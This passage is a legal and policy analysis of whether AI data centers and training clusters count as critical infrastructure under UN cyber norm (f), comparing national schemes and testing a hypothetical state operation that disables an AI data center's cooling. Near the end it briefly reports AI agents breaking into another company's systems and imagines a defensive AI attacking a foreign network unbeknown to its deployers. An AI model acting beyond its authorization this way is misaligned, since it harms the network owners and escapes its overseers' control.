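Under the Chinese regulations, a training cluster could qualify as critical infrastructure without serving the public, because harm to national security is enough. The regulations also cover data leaks, which the American definition does not, so Chinese regulators could treat a system as critical because someone might steal the model weights it holds. The regulations do not show whether any regulator has done so, and they do not require departments to publish their decisions.

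China amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, effective January 1, 2026. The amended law promises state support for AI research and for building infrastructure such as computing power. That provision does not classify AI computing as critical information infrastructure, which regulators still designate through their selection process. The law also raises the maximum fine to 10 million yuan for violations with especially serious consequences, such as critical information infrastructure losing its main function.

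### Australia: classes of asset

In 2021, Australia's Parliament added "critical data storage or processing asset" to the classes of critical asset in the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018. A data center belongs to this class if its operator uses it wholly or primarily to provide storage or processing to a government body on a commercial basis. It also belongs if the customer is a company responsible for another critical asset, such as a bank or an electricity network, and the service involves "business critical data". Such data includes personal information about at least 20,000 people and the information needed to run the critical asset.

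The operator must also know that it has such a customer, so the Act requires companies responsible for critical assets to tell their data providers when business critical data is involved. A data center could therefore gain or lose the status through a change in its contracts alone.

A developer's private training site has no customer of either kind, so it falls outside this class. It could enter the class if the developer began processing data for a federal department. The minister can also privately declare an individual asset critical when public knowledge of its status would create a security risk. This power could in principle cover a training cluster of national importance.

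Parliament amended the Act again in November 2024. Since December 2024, the systems in which a critical asset's owner stores business critical data have counted as part of the asset, so a bank's own data hall is now covered even though data storage is not the bank's business. New security rules for telecommunications companies followed in April 2025. Neither change concerns AI models or training. The Act's definitions are public, but it bars the government from publishing its register of critical assets.

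### Singapore: providers of digital services

Singapore's Cybersecurity Act 2018 lets the Commissioner of Cybersecurity designate particular computers or systems as critical information infrastructure when an essential service depends on them. In May 2024, Parliament passed amendments extending the Act to virtual computers, so that an essential system remains subject to the Act if its operator moves it to a rented cloud.

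The same amendments created a separate status for major providers of "foundational digital infrastructure", meaning cloud computing and data center facilities. The commissioner may designate a provider if the loss of its service could disrupt many organizations in Singapore. The provider must then follow security standards and report serious incidents.

Singapore's Parliament kept foundational status separate from critical information infrastructure status, and a cloud company designated as foundational does not automatically have both. It is therefore less clear than in Britain whether Singapore regards such a company as critical infrastructure in the UN sense, though it would be odd for the government to regulate a service as foundational and then deny that it was critical.

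A training site that sells no cloud or data center service falls outside this part of the law. Its owner might fit a third category in the amendments, "entities of special cybersecurity interest". These entities hold sensitive information or perform functions whose disruption would significantly harm interests such as defense or the economy. An AI developer with valuable model weights could plausibly qualify, but the law does not mention AI developers.

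The government brought the changes on critical information infrastructure into force on October 31, 2025, and left the provisions on foundational services and entities of special interest until later. Designation is by written notice to the company, and the Act does not provide for a public register.

### The schemes compared

| Jurisdiction | Legal basis | Commercial data centers | Training-only clusters | Models | What outsiders can see |
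|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Statutory definition of 2001; NSM-22 (2024) | Through existing sectors, if vital enough | Possible on security or economic grounds | Definition could include them; no sector names them | Sectors, but not the most important entities |
| European Union | NIS2 and CER (2022) | Yes under NIS2, if the provider is medium-sized or larger; CER by selection | Not a developer's own site, unless NIS2 covers the developer for another reason | Not named; online access is arguably a cloud service | Services and size rules; no duty to publish names |
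| China | Cybersecurity Law (amended 2025); 2021 regulations | If a regulator selects them | If a regulator selects them | Not named; a system holding one could qualify | Fields and criteria; no duty to publish decisions |
| Australia | Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 | If they mainly serve government or critical-asset customers | Only by ministerial declaration | Not named | Asset classes, but not the register |
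| Singapore | Cybersecurity Act 2018; 2024 amendments | By designation of major providers | No specific category; owner could be an entity of special interest | Not named | Criteria; no public register |
| United Kingdom | Ministerial statement of 2024 | Yes, as a class | Yes, on the wording of the statement | No | The class, but not the most critical sites |

None of the six publicly names frontier models or AI developers as critical infrastructure. The EU comes closest to regulating them as something a society must protect. Its AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models, to secure both the model and its physical infrastructure. But the Act regulates the safety of AI products, and this duty does not make the model critical infrastructure.

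Several governments keep their critical infrastructure lists secret, so an AI developer may already be on one without the public knowing. American experts discuss designation in the United States as still to come. Kolasky told CyberScoop in August 2026 that he expected companies like OpenAI and Anthropic to be designated eventually, and Hayden expected the same for frontier models, whether in a new sector or an existing one.

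## What follows from letting each state decide what is critical

Gaps in national lists leave AI computing outside norm (f) only if a facility must be listed to gain the norm's protection. A facility might instead have that protection already because of what people depend on it for, and a listing would only record this. The UN experts never chose between these views, and parts of their guidance support each.

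### Two readings of a designation

On the first reading, norm (f) protects a facility only if a state has designated it as critical. The norm covers "critical infrastructure", but the experts left the term undefined and let each state decide what it includes. An unlisted data center therefore has no more protection under norm (f) than an ordinary commercial building, though wrecking it may still break international law.

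On the second reading, a facility is critical because of its function. A data center whose failure would stop a city from dispatching ambulances is critical even if the state has not designated it as such. A designation is good evidence of that function, but the protection does not depend on being designated.

The British government designated data centers as a class of critical infrastructure on September 12, 2024. On the first reading, a foreign state that wrecked a data center in Slough on September 11 would not have damaged critical infrastructure, but one that did so a day later would have. On the second reading, the date makes no difference because the data center did the same work on both days.

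In a real case of this kind, Russian military intelligence officers broke into a US state's voter registration system in 2016, but the American government did not designate election systems as critical infrastructure until January 2017. Jeh Johnson, then secretary of homeland security, justified the designation by saying that the systems already met the legal definition, which is the second reading. The intruders copied records and did no known damage, so norm (f) would have been hard to apply anyway.

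Neither reading always gives AI computing more protection than the other. The table below shows only whether the target counts as critical, and the other five conditions of norm (f) would still have to hold.

| Facility | If designation creates the protection | If function creates it |
|---|---|---|
| British data center that serves hospitals | Critical | Critical |
| Similar data center in a country with no list | Not critical | Critical |
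| British site used only for training | Critical | Doubtful |
| Training-only site in a country with no list | Not critical | Doubtful |

### What the 2021 expert report supports

The best evidence for the first reading is the experts' choice of verb in paragraph 44, where each state "determines", rather than "identifies", which infrastructure it deems critical. They put that sentence in their guidance on norm (f), so it is hard to limit it to how a state protects its own facilities. In paragraph 45 they also wrote of states "designating other infrastructures as critical", as though designation enlarged the category.

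Two other passages give the second reading only weak support. In paragraph 48 of the report, the experts wrote that a designation "can be helpful for protecting" infrastructure, which suggests that infrastructure can count without one. But that paragraph explains norm (g), and the protection in question is probably the kind a government gives its own facilities, such as security rules and advice. In paragraph 45, the experts added that they did not condone attacks on categories they had left out. That caveat addresses gaps in their own examples, not in a government's list, and an attack can be wrong even if norm (f) does not cover it.

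Countries with no list are a bigger problem for the first reading. Pawlak and Géry (2024) wrote in *Why the World Needs a New Cyber Treaty for Critical Infrastructure* that most countries lack legislation to protect critical infrastructure from cyberattacks. In July 2026 the Pacific Islands Forum told a United Nations meeting that its members were at varying stages of carrying out the norms, which includes identifying their critical infrastructure. If designation creates the protection, a foreign state could disable the only hospital in a country with no list, and this would not count as damaging critical infrastructure. The experts are very unlikely to have meant that, since they put health care first among their examples.

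The *UN OEWG 2021-2025 Final Report* (2025) also suggests, though states may not have intended it, that designation is not a precondition for protection. It lists "voluntary designation" among the measures that can protect infrastructure, along with risk assessments and training, and it would be odd for protection to depend on an optional measure.

The second reading also has a problem. If the host government's decision is only evidence of a facility's function, whoever is deciding whether to attack makes the final judgment about that function, although paragraph 44 suggests they should not.

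The text fits best with a position between the two. A public designation by the host state should normally be enough to establish that a facility is critical, but a facility without one should be judged by its function. States have not agreed on this, but it gives paragraph 44 some effect without leaving unlisted hospitals unprotected. A data center used to dispatch ambulances would hardly need a designation. Designation matters most for facilities whose importance is hard to see, such as a training cluster with no customers, because little else would show that a society depends on them.

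### Secret lists

Governments that withhold the names of critical sites have an understandable reason, since an enemy could use the list to choose targets. But norm (f) can only influence a foreign planner who has some idea which facilities it covers.

Suppose a foreign intelligence agency disables a cloud company's servers because a criminal group rents some of them, and the company is on a secret list of critical infrastructure. The agency meant to damage the servers but did not know that they were critical. The experts did not say whether "intentionally" in norm (f) covers this. If an attacker must know that its target is critical, the norm protects secretly listed infrastructure only when its importance is already obvious. If the attacker need not know, a government can fall short of the norm without having had any way to tell that it applied.

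Judging a target by its function solves only part of the problem. Under paragraph 46, a planner is supposed to find out what depends on the target. That is easy enough for a power station, but many customers may share the same machines in a cloud data center, and an outsider may be unable to tell a hospital's prescriptions from a retailer's website.

Governments can reduce the uncertainty without revealing where critical sites are. Britain did so by naming the class without identifying the most important sites. A government can also warn another privately. Colombia suggested a more general remedy in July 2026, inviting states to publish their interpretations of particular norms. A state that did this for norm (f) could say whether it regards commercial data centers or training clusters as critical.

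### Long lists

The 2021 expert report does not limit how much a state may list. Under the EU's first network security directive, from 2016, most member states identified fewer than 500 operators of essential services. Finland identified almost 11,000, many of them in health care, according to Pawlak and Géry. A foreign government would learn little about what to avoid in Finland from a list that long.

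If a state listed too much infrastructure as critical, norm (f) would become less useful for singling out particular targets. The norm covers only conduct that already breaches international law, so a longer list would not outlaw anything new. If a state called every server critical, its complaint about an attack on critical infrastructure would mean no more than a complaint about an unlawful cyberattack.

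Pawlak and Géry expect governments to limit their lists because listing an operator commits the government to supervising it and the operator to spending money on security and reporting. The argument is sensible where a listing triggers legal duties, although those duties did not stop Finland. It is much weaker for a designation like the British one of 2024, which imposed no duties on anybody. A government that makes such a designation mainly risks political criticism, since critics can cite norm (g) whenever it leaves a designated building without security rules.

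### Borders, and listings that other states reject

A developer's private training site belongs to a class designated as critical in Britain, but the same site in France would probably fall outside NIS2. The same operation against the same machines could therefore meet the target condition in one country but not the other. This seldom matters for power stations, because national lists so commonly include electricity. Governments are still deciding how to classify AI computing, so such differences will be common for some time. Cloud software can also move a hospital's computing work from a listed site to an unlisted one abroad without the hospital noticing.

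No UN text obliges other states to accept a listing. When states called designation a national "prerogative", they accepted that nobody else may overrule the choice at home, but this does not mean the choice binds other governments when they classify their targets. Suppose a state listed the servers from which its intelligence service breaks into foreign banks. Other governments would surely refuse to treat those servers as off limits. They could cite paragraph 43, where the experts described critical infrastructure as the backbone of a society's vital functions.

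Listing data centers is nowhere near that abuse, but a class as broad as Britain's still invites a milder objection. A rival could accept the designation for cloud services that hospitals use but question it for a training site, because the site serves a company or an army and no essential function of society. Nobody could settle the dispute, so it would continue in public statements. The listing would still help Britain, because the rival would have to explain why it knew better than the British government what people in Britain depend on.

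### The case for leaving the choice to governments

Countries depend on different infrastructure. At the July 2026 session, Vanuatu's delegate said the country's survival depends on a multi-hazard warning network, emergency broadcasting and the systems that coordinate relief across 83 islands. Bangladesh's delegate said the country relies on a small number of landing stations for undersea cables. A list of critical infrastructure written for a large continental economy might not put any of these near the top. The importance of a data center also varies by country. One hall may hold most of a small country's government records, while few people would notice the loss of a hall of the same size in northern Virginia.

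National choice also lets the norms keep up with technology. Brazil's delegate said the norms have stayed relevant because their drafters focused on actions rather than specific technologies. Britain could add data centers nine years after the experts wrote the norms, without other states' approval. A list fixed in 2015 would almost certainly have omitted AI data centers, and changing it would have required another agreement.

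Insisting on a common definition might also have prevented any agreement. *Unpacking the United Nations Open-Ended Working Group on ICT* (Dominioni and Persi Paoli, 2026) reports that delegations in the 2021–2025 working group understood "critical infrastructure" differently, and that a proposal to delineate the term met opposition. Delegations were divided even over a shared glossary of cyber threats. Cuba, Iran, Russia and Syria favored it, while Australia, the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom were more critical. Governments that cannot agree on a glossary are unlikely to agree on a list that restricts their own cyber operations. This doesn't prove that a list would have prevented agreement on the norms in 2015, but states have repeatedly reached consensus on text that gives a few examples and lets each state decide what is critical.

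These are good reasons for a government to decide what is critical in its own country, but weaker reasons for it to keep its criteria secret or to expect foreign governments to accept a listing without an explanation.

### Attempts at a shared list

#### The sixteen American sectors

At a summit in Geneva on June 16, 2021, President Biden gave President Putin a list of the sixteen sectors that American policy treats as critical and said they should be off limits to attack. The two presidents agreed that experts from both countries would discuss what should be off limits, but Putin did not publicly accept the list.

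In early July, REvil, a Russian-speaking criminal group, spread ransomware through the software company Kaseya and hit as many as 1,500 businesses. Biden pressed Putin about the attack by telephone a week later. In September another gang, BlackMatter, attacked an Iowa farm cooperative. The cooperative's negotiator argued that the cooperative was critical infrastructure, since food and agriculture is one of the sixteen sectors. BlackMatter replied that its own published rules about what it would spare did not cover the cooperative.

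Russia arrested REvil members in January 2022, at Washington's request. In February, about an hour before its troops invaded Ukraine, Russia disabled thousands of satellite modems on a European network owned by the American company Viasat. The attack also cut off remote monitoring of wind turbines in Germany. Russian officials said in April that the United States had closed the channel for cyber talks.

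The American list was not a fair test of norm (f), because the norm covers the criminal gangs' attacks only if a state knowingly supported them, and the Viasat network served customers in Europe. But the episode shows the weakness of a list that one side writes. The list's breadth was also a problem, since the commercial facilities sector includes hotels, casinos and shopping malls, and Putin could hardly have promised that no hacker in Russia would target any of them. The list probably covered most commercial data centers too, though it did not name them.

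#### The public core of the internet

Another approach is to single out something every country uses. The Dutch scholar Dennis Broeders developed the idea of the internet's "public core" in a 2015 report for a Dutch government advisory council. In 2017 the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace, an international group of former officials and experts, turned it into a proposed norm that neither states nor anyone else should intentionally and substantially damage the core's general availability or integrity. The commission defined the core as the systems that route traffic, the naming and numbering systems, the cryptography that establishes security and identity, and the physical transmission media.

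The proposal never became a twelfth UN norm, but its phrase about the internet's "general availability or integrity" reappeared in the 2021 experts' examples of critical infrastructure. Dominioni and Persi Paoli report that India, the Netherlands and Canada were among the states that stressed the public core in the later working group. The experts described this infrastructure as critical because of what it does for several countries at once, which also supports the second reading of designation.

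Few AI facilities would benefit. A data center that trains or runs AI models depends on the internet but does not usually keep it running. If it failed, people would lose the AI service but could still send email. Supporters of similar treatment for AI would have to show that many countries rely on the same few facilities or models to a comparable degree.

#### A treaty on critical infrastructure

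Pawlak and Géry, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, proposed a binding treaty and dealt with the problem of definition by separating two kinds of obligation. The first kind would require states to take measures such as adopting security standards, sharing information and helping one another. For these obligations, each state could decide which of its infrastructure the treaty covered, within agreed sectors or criteria, because a state that listed more would take on more obligations itself without harming other states.

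Prohibitions are harder because a state that promises not to attack something needs to know what it has promised. The treaty would have to specify the infrastructure, and then "anything not expressly forbidden might be considered allowed." Pawlak and Géry suggested defining prohibited effects instead of targets. In their example of an attack on the computers that run wind farms, the test would be the harm to citizens and businesses. They conceded that states would then have to agree on which effects to prohibit. They also answered the worry that a treaty would make everything outside it a target, pointing out that general international law would still protect the rest.

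A rule based on effects would work well for hospital clouds. If an operation stopped doctors from reading patient records, the rule would apply whether the host state had listed the data center publicly, secretly or not at all. The rule would do little for a training cluster unless it covered damage to the economy or to national security, and governments would find it hardest to agree on those effects.

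The two authors thought states were more likely to reach consensus on the duties than on the prohibitions. They also expected the states most often associated with hostile operations to resist any serious procedure for settling disputes. Agreement has not become easier to reach since 2024. In the July 2026 debate on norms, Cuba asked for a broad binding instrument, while Portugal, South Korea and others wanted to focus on implementing the existing norms.

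### The UN record from 2021 to 2026

The examples in UN texts have changed since 2021, and data centers have come up only as something vulnerable.

| Text or meeting | Examples of critical infrastructure | Data centers, cloud or AI |
|---|---|---|
| Working group report, March 2021 | Medical facilities, financial services, energy, water, transportation, sanitation | Not among the examples |
| Expert report, May 2021 | Most of the same, plus education, telecommunications, elections and the technical basis of the internet | Not among the examples |
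| Working group final report, July 2025 | Concern about "specific sectors", without a list of them; separate mentions of elections, undersea cables and satellite networks | Data centers and cloud services as vulnerable technologies; AI systems as needing security |
| Chair's summary of the threats debate, July 2026 | Health, education, public administration, financial services, undersea cables | AI as an emerging technology that affects security |

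The first United Nations working group was cautious about listing critical infrastructure. In its March 2021 report, it introduced its six examples with "may include", straight after affirming each state's prerogative to decide what is critical. It added that private companies may own such infrastructure and that it may operate across several states, both of which are true of most cloud computing. Another United Nations text from the same process records broad agreement that measures to promote responsible behavior should remain "technology-neutral". That principle does not rule out naming data centers, but a cautious delegation could cite it to argue against singling out AI.

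In the 2021–2025 working group, delegations promoted particular sectors. Dominioni and Persi Paoli record calls to recognize the critical nature of four:

- health care, from Switzerland, Israel, Bangladesh, Ireland and Sierra Leone
- the public core of the internet
- electoral infrastructure, from the Netherlands, Singapore, the European Union and Iraq
- civil aviation, from Israel, Singapore, Bangladesh and the Democratic Republic of the Congo

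Delegations also mentioned cloud infrastructure when they discussed risks to communications. South Africa made the clearest request to protect AI by name when it proposed a separate norm in March 2024. The proposal, which would have left the examples under norm (f) unchanged, was unsuccessful.

The states that opposed the attempt to delineate critical infrastructure are harder to identify. Dominioni and Persi Paoli cite statements on it by Colombia, Ecuador, Russia, the European Union, Australia and the United States, but they don't say which side each took.

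At the Global Mechanism's first substantive session in July 2026, several delegations again named specific sectors. Pakistan wanted clear commitments that critical infrastructure, "especially healthcare, energy, and water", would stay off limits in peace and in conflict. *EU Statement* (2026), published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gave hospitals, financial institutions and energy grids as examples. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, China proposed improving the norms on critical infrastructure and named energy, transport, water, finance, public services and e-government. China also wanted states to refrain from stealing key data from such infrastructure, which would go beyond the damage and impairment that norm (f) covers. China raised frontier AI models separately, as a security risk that needs safeguards.

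Vanuatu's delegate opposed new norms, saying that the task was "observance, not expansion", but in the same statement invited states to affirm that the existing norms cover systems for disaster preparedness and response. Vanuatu evidently saw a new example as an interpretation of norm (f) rather than an addition to it. A state that wanted data centers covered could make the same argument, even to governments that oppose new norms.

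Some delegations did raise data centers. UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* (2026), a summary that the UN's disarmament research institute prepared with the help of AI tools, reports particular concern about disruption to undersea cables, orbital infrastructure and data centers. It cites the Pacific Islands Forum, Bangladesh, Ghana and Switzerland for all three together. Bangladesh's statement mentions cables but not data centers, so the citation does not show that each of the four raised data centers. Expressing concern about disruption is also much weaker than asking to add data centers to the examples of critical infrastructure.

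States resisted new norms much more explicitly than new examples of critical infrastructure. The Pacific Islands Forum, South Korea, Portugal and Botswana put implementing the existing norms first, but none of them objected to data centers in those statements. Brazil was willing to consider new norms if there was consensus. It also praised wording that avoids specific technologies. Such wording would fit a data center defined by the services it supports better than it would fit a frontier model.

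The next opportunity is in the week of December 7, 2026, when the Mechanism's first thematic group, which Australia and Egypt are to guide, meets. UNIDIR gives its subject as "Emerging ICT threats and impacts of technological developments affecting critical infrastructure". That title describes new technology as affecting critical infrastructure but leaves open whether AI computing is itself part of it. South Africa proposed that the group discuss norms (f), (g) and (h), and Malawi supported close attention to them. The African Union Commission wanted the group to prioritize both critical infrastructure and AI, while the EU suggested protecting health care from ransomware as one topic. The group can make recommendations, but the plenary works by consensus and its next substantive session is in 2027, so UN guidance that names data centers could not come before then.

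## A peacetime cyber operation against a commercial AI data center

A designation settles only one of the six conditions in norm (f). The hypothetical below applies all six to a commercial data center with many customers, the kind of AI facility that fits the norm best.

Two countries are at peace. An intelligence service from one of them breaks into the building controls of a 200-megawatt data center in the other and switches off the cooling. The servers overheat within minutes and shut themselves down, and the operator takes 36 hours to regain control and restart them. Sixty percent of the site's capacity runs AI models for hospitals, banks and the public, and the rest trains new models. During the outage, hospitals postpone some procedures because the software that reads their scans is unavailable. Banks check suspicious payments by hand, and people lose access to a popular AI assistant.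 Nobody is hurt, and all the equipment works again afterward. The host country has publicly listed data centers as critical infrastructure, as Britain has.

### The five easier conditions

An intelligence service is an organ of the state, so international law treats its acts as the state's own. CCDCOE's *Scenario 03* reaches the same conclusion about an invented case in which spies cut off part of a country's electricity. Hiring criminals would not free the foreign government of responsibility. In her 2022 speech *International Law in Future Frontiers*, Braverman, then Britain's attorney general, said that a state is responsible for a ransomware gang's unlawful operations if the state directs or controls the gang closely enough.

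Proving who did it may take much longer than restoring the cooling. In the UN General Assembly's 2021 report, the experts advised a victim to consider an incident's technical attributes, scale, impact and wider context, and to consult the other state. International law does not oblige the victim to publish its evidence, according to ComplexDiscovery's *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations*, which summarizes a 2026 paper by Agnes Kasper and Karine Veersalu on NATO members' published legal positions. The rest of this example assumes that the host has proof.

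The service plainly uses ICT, since the intruders never enter the building. It also acts intentionally, because it deliberately stops the cooling for the whole building. Even if it only wanted to delay the training, that motive does not make the hospital outage an accident. Whether an impairment must be intentional is unsettled, and the question would matter if the service had aimed at one hall and its code had accidentally spread to the others.

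The host's designation makes the data center critical infrastructure, and the hospitals' reliance on it points the same way.

Because the equipment survived, the outage is an impairment rather than damage, so norm (f) applies only if services to the public suffered, which they did. The foreign state would have a better argument if the hospitals and banks had switched to another data center within seconds and no patient had noticed. The host could reply that the norm concerns the use of this infrastructure to provide services, and that it provided none for a day and a half. An operation that stopped only the training would be much harder to bring under norm (f).

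### Whether the shutdown breaches international law

The remaining condition is that the operation violate the foreign state's obligations under international law. Norm (f) does not specify which obligations count. The main candidates are the ban on the use of force, which the shutdown probably does not breach; the rule against intervention, which it may breach; and the duty to respect sovereignty, which, in most governments' view, it probably breaches.

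#### The ban on the use of force

The UN Charter bans the threat or use of force between states. Governments apply the ban to cyber operations by looking at their effects. International Law Blog's *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026) names Australia, Estonia, France and the United States as states that take this approach. It lists death, injury, physical destruction and severe disruption of critical infrastructure among the effects that may qualify as a use of force. Many NATO members would also take severe economic harm into account.

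The 36-hour shutdown probably falls short of a use of force. In the CCDCOE scenario, tens of thousands of households lose power, many for days, and the analysis still finds it doubtful that this is a use of force, because nothing is physically damaged and nobody is injured. Losing AI services for a day and a half is hardly more serious. If patients had died because an emergency department lost its software, the host would have a much stronger case.

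Even if the shutdown was a use of force, the host might not have the right to respond militarily. Self-defense requires an armed attack, which most NATO members consider graver than a use of force, though the United States does not separate the two. Some legal experts think severe but non-destructive effects on critical infrastructure could amount to an armed attack. Even on their view, the host would struggle to show that military action was necessary, because the cooling was already back on.

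#### Non-intervention

The rule of non-intervention prohibits a state from using coercion to interfere in matters that another state is entitled to decide for itself, such as its political system or foreign policy. *Sovereignty in the Age of Cyber* gives altering the recorded votes in an election as the standard example. It also notes that little state practice shows where the rule's limits lie for cyber activity.

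On the traditional understanding, whether the shutdown is a prohibited intervention depends on its purpose. If the foreign government threatens further outages until the host lifts its restrictions on AI chip exports, it is coercing the host over trade policy, and the attempt is unlawful even if the host refuses. If the service only wants to hurt a competitor or test its malware, it is not trying to make the host government do anything, so the same 36 hours of disruption may not be a prohibited intervention.

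Britain understands coercion more broadly. Braverman argued that an operation can be coercive if it deprives a state of control over matters that the state may freely decide, even if no one can identify a particular decision the state was forced to take. She counted essential medical services among a state's sovereign functions. Her examples of conduct that could be unlawful included "causing hospital computer systems to cease functioning" and disrupting systems that support lending, saving and insurance across an economy.

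The shutdown comes close to Braverman's hospital example, but the hospitals' own computers kept running and only the AI software stopped. The banks worked more slowly, which falls short of disrupting lending across the economy. Braverman also said that the scale and effect of an operation matter, and that it must restrict medical services "coercively". She did not explain how a coercive interruption of health care differs from a merely harmful one, which leaves lawyers much to argue about. A British lawyer could reasonably find a breach here, though a government that holds to the traditional understanding might not.

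#### Sovereignty

Sovereignty gives a state supreme authority over its own territory. Most governments that have published a position hold that violating another state's sovereignty by cyber means is unlawful in itself, even without coercion or force. Many of them draw on the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a 2017 study by legal experts of how existing law applies to cyber operations. The manual describes two kinds of violation: infringement of a state's territorial integrity, and interference with or usurpation of its inherently governmental functions.

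Physical damage on another state's territory clearly infringes its territorial integrity. Loss of function is harder to judge. The national positions in CCDCOE's *Sovereignty* show that several governments would count it in a case like this one:

- Norway includes making a system lose its function and gives the example of malware that encrypts data so that nobody can use it "for a substantial period of time".
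- Germany accepts that some substantial software failures may be violations, but excludes effects below a certain threshold.
- Japan has stated that causing loss of function in critical infrastructure, including medical institutions, may violate sovereignty.
- Canada asks whether the loss of function causes significant harmful effects similar to those of physical damage.

A 36-hour loss of 120 megawatts of computing for hospitals, banks and the public would probably meet the first three tests. Canada's test is stricter. Canada considers an operation likely not a violation if the victim only has to reboot or reinstall an operating system, and the operator restored these servers more or less by rebooting them. But that example concerns negligible effects. The postponed procedures are the better measure of harm here, and Canada expressly takes disruption of essential services into account.

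The hospitals also give the host a good argument about governmental functions. Canada counts health care, and the services it depends on, among these functions. Its examples include an operation that blocks access to patient records, putting patients' health or lives at risk, whether or not it causes damage. The host would have to show that the postponed procedures created such a risk. Norway adds that a function still counts as governmental when a private body performs it under powers the government has delegated. Neither argument helps much with the banks or the AI assistant. Commercial banking is essential to an economy, but governments do not usually regard it as inherently governmental.

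Some states set a much lower threshold. France holds that any unauthorized penetration of its systems by another state breaches its sovereignty. On that view, the foreign service broke the law by gaining access, before it interfered with the cooling. China and Iran have described unauthorized intrusion in similar terms. Thailand stated in July 2025 that sovereignty applies in full in cyberspace, according to CADE's *Three nations outline cyber law views ahead of UN talks*.

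The United Kingdom disagrees with all of them about the rule itself. It accepts sovereignty as a general principle but denies that the principle prohibits any cyber operations beyond those already barred by the rule of non-intervention. Braverman said that any further prohibition must be clearly established in international law, and she wanted to protect the ordinary, legitimate cyber activity that constantly crosses borders. The United States has been less explicit, saying in 2021 only that a cyber operation in another country may violate international law "in certain circumstances".

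The British view would greatly narrow norm (f). *Sovereignty in Cyberspace* (2017), a defense of sovereignty as a binding rule, points out that most hostile state cyber operations fall below the thresholds of the other rules, so they could only violate sovereignty. If there is no such rule, most of these operations break no international law and fall outside norm (f), however critical the target. A foreign government that shut down the data center's cooling merely to test its malware could then deny that the norm covered its action.

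Britain is in a small minority of states that do not treat sovereignty as a rule. Kasper and Veersalu found 27 of NATO's 32 members on record by early 2026, individually or through an EU declaration, and most of them treat it as one. The European Union told the Global Mechanism in 2026 that more than 100 states had published legal positions, individually or collectively, though it did not claim that they all agreed about sovereignty. The disagreement may matter less than it seems for the 36-hour shutdown, because French, Norwegian and British lawyers could all call the operation unlawful. The French lawyer would object to the intrusion, the Norwegian to the loss of function and the British to the coercive effect on health care.

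### Whether calling AI critical changes the legal answer

Norm (f) treats critical infrastructure status and illegality as separate conditions, but the status may also affect whether an operation is illegal. Tsvetelina van Benthem raised this possibility in an October 2026 EJIL: Talk! post titled *Two nodes of interaction between AI and the obligation to respect state sovereignty*. She observed that AI is beginning to underpin health care, the economy and national security, and cited the British designation of data centers. Such designations matter mainly in domestic law, but in her view they may also affect how obligations derived from sovereignty apply. She analyzed the question using the two kinds of violation in the *Tallinn Manual*. Her analysis assumes that an obligation to respect sovereignty exists, so it doesn't address the British objection.

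According to the German government, an operation's effect on critical infrastructure "may indicate" a violation of sovereignty but cannot be one in itself, partly because states have no uniform definition of critical infrastructure. For New Zealand, the relevant facts include the nature of the target, the objective of the operation and the scale of its effects. Designating the data center as critical infrastructure would therefore help the host state show that the 36-hour outage was serious, but it would not make a trivial intrusion unlawful.

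Designating a data center as critical helps less with the second kind of violation. A government can designate one because banks need it, but that does not make banking a function of government. The host state would have to prove from the customers' actual use that the site supports a government function such as health care, tax collection or elections.

Van Benthem also asked whether a state can violate sovereignty without meaning to. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, another AI company. Van Benthem imagined a similar accident between states, in which a government's defensive AI system attacks a foreign network without the people who deployed it knowing. Canada considers unintended consequences when it assesses a violation of sovereignty. If a defensive AI system accidentally switched off the data center's cooling, the state responsible could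 have broken the law in Canada's view and still argue that it had not acted "intentionally" under norm (f).

### Three variations on the example

Small changes to the facts make the disagreement about sovereignty much more important. The table shows whether the operation would breach international law under each view. The other conditions of norm (f) have to be assessed separately.

| View of sovereignty | 36-hour shutdown | Copying data only | Ten-minute outage |
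|---|---|---|---|
| Any unauthorized access is a violation (France, African Union) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Harmful effects are necessary (Canada, Germany, Norway) | Probably | Probably not | Probably not |
| No separate rule (United Kingdom) | Only if coercive | Very unlikely | Very unlikely |

#### The service only copies data

If the intruders leave the cooling alone and only copy the developer's model weights and training data, the hospitals notice nothing. Norm (f) does not cover copying alone, even if a government regards the intrusion as unlawful, because copying is neither damage nor impairment.

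Whether the theft is unlawful depends on how strictly states interpret sovereignty, which AI may be changing. In *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (July 2026), Masahiro Kurosaki, a Japanese professor of international law, argues that a strict rule of sovereignty protects a country's own networks but also restricts its spying and hacking abroad. In Kurosaki's classification, France and the African Union's 55 members chose protection. Most Western states took a middle position, under which an operation violates sovereignty only if it has harmful effects. Britain and the United States kept the most freedom to operate, which suits countries with powerful intelligence agencies.

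In Kurosaki's view, AI makes that freedom riskier for the United States and Britain. Both now have AI assets that they badly want to protect, and their legal positions do not cover the most likely harm, which is theft of a model's weights. A government can't recall stolen weights, and a thief can strip out the model's safeguards. But the original model is undamaged and keeps working, so a test based on effects does not cover the theft. The British version of non-intervention does not cover it either, because losing the weights does not deprive a government of control over its decisions. Kurosaki adds that corrupted training data can leave a hidden fault in a model for months before anyone can prove harm.

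He compares this with the theft of more than 21 million people's background-check records from the US Office of Personnel Management, discovered in 2015. American officials suspected China, but a former head of the CIA and the National Security Agency called it "honorable espionage work". Kurosaki thinks that attitude is harder to defend for model weights, because a rival that steals them gains a capability rather than just information about another country's capabilities. The US government treated weights as a capability in an export control on advanced weights, which it rescinded in May 2025.

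Kurosaki expects these interests to push customary law, the rules that states follow because they accept them as binding, toward treating any unauthorized access as a violation. He has good evidence that interests have changed, including the export control, British plans that describe AI computing as a strategic asset, and an American executive order of June 2026 on defending AI systems. His evidence that the law will follow is weaker. None of these documents states that copying a model is unlawful, and Kurosaki acknowledges that domestic legislation does not by itself show what a state accepts as international law. A government can also want to protect its own model weights while continuing to steal those of others. Kasper and Veersalu's survey found that NATO members largely agreed that operations with negligible effects are not breaches, and Canada expressly says that cyber espionage does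 not violate sovereignty.

If customary law changed as Kurosaki predicts, a victim of copying would gain the right to take countermeasures, but norm (f) would still not apply. The change would matter more to the norm when an operation slightly disrupts a service to the public and the remaining doubt is whether the operation was unlawful.

#### The host has listed nothing

The legal analysis of the 36-hour shutdown barely changes if the host country has no list of critical infrastructure, because none of the three rules requires a designation. Germany states that an operation can violate sovereignty even if the target is not critical, and it defines critical infrastructure by its role in keeping the state and society running, which does not depend on a list.

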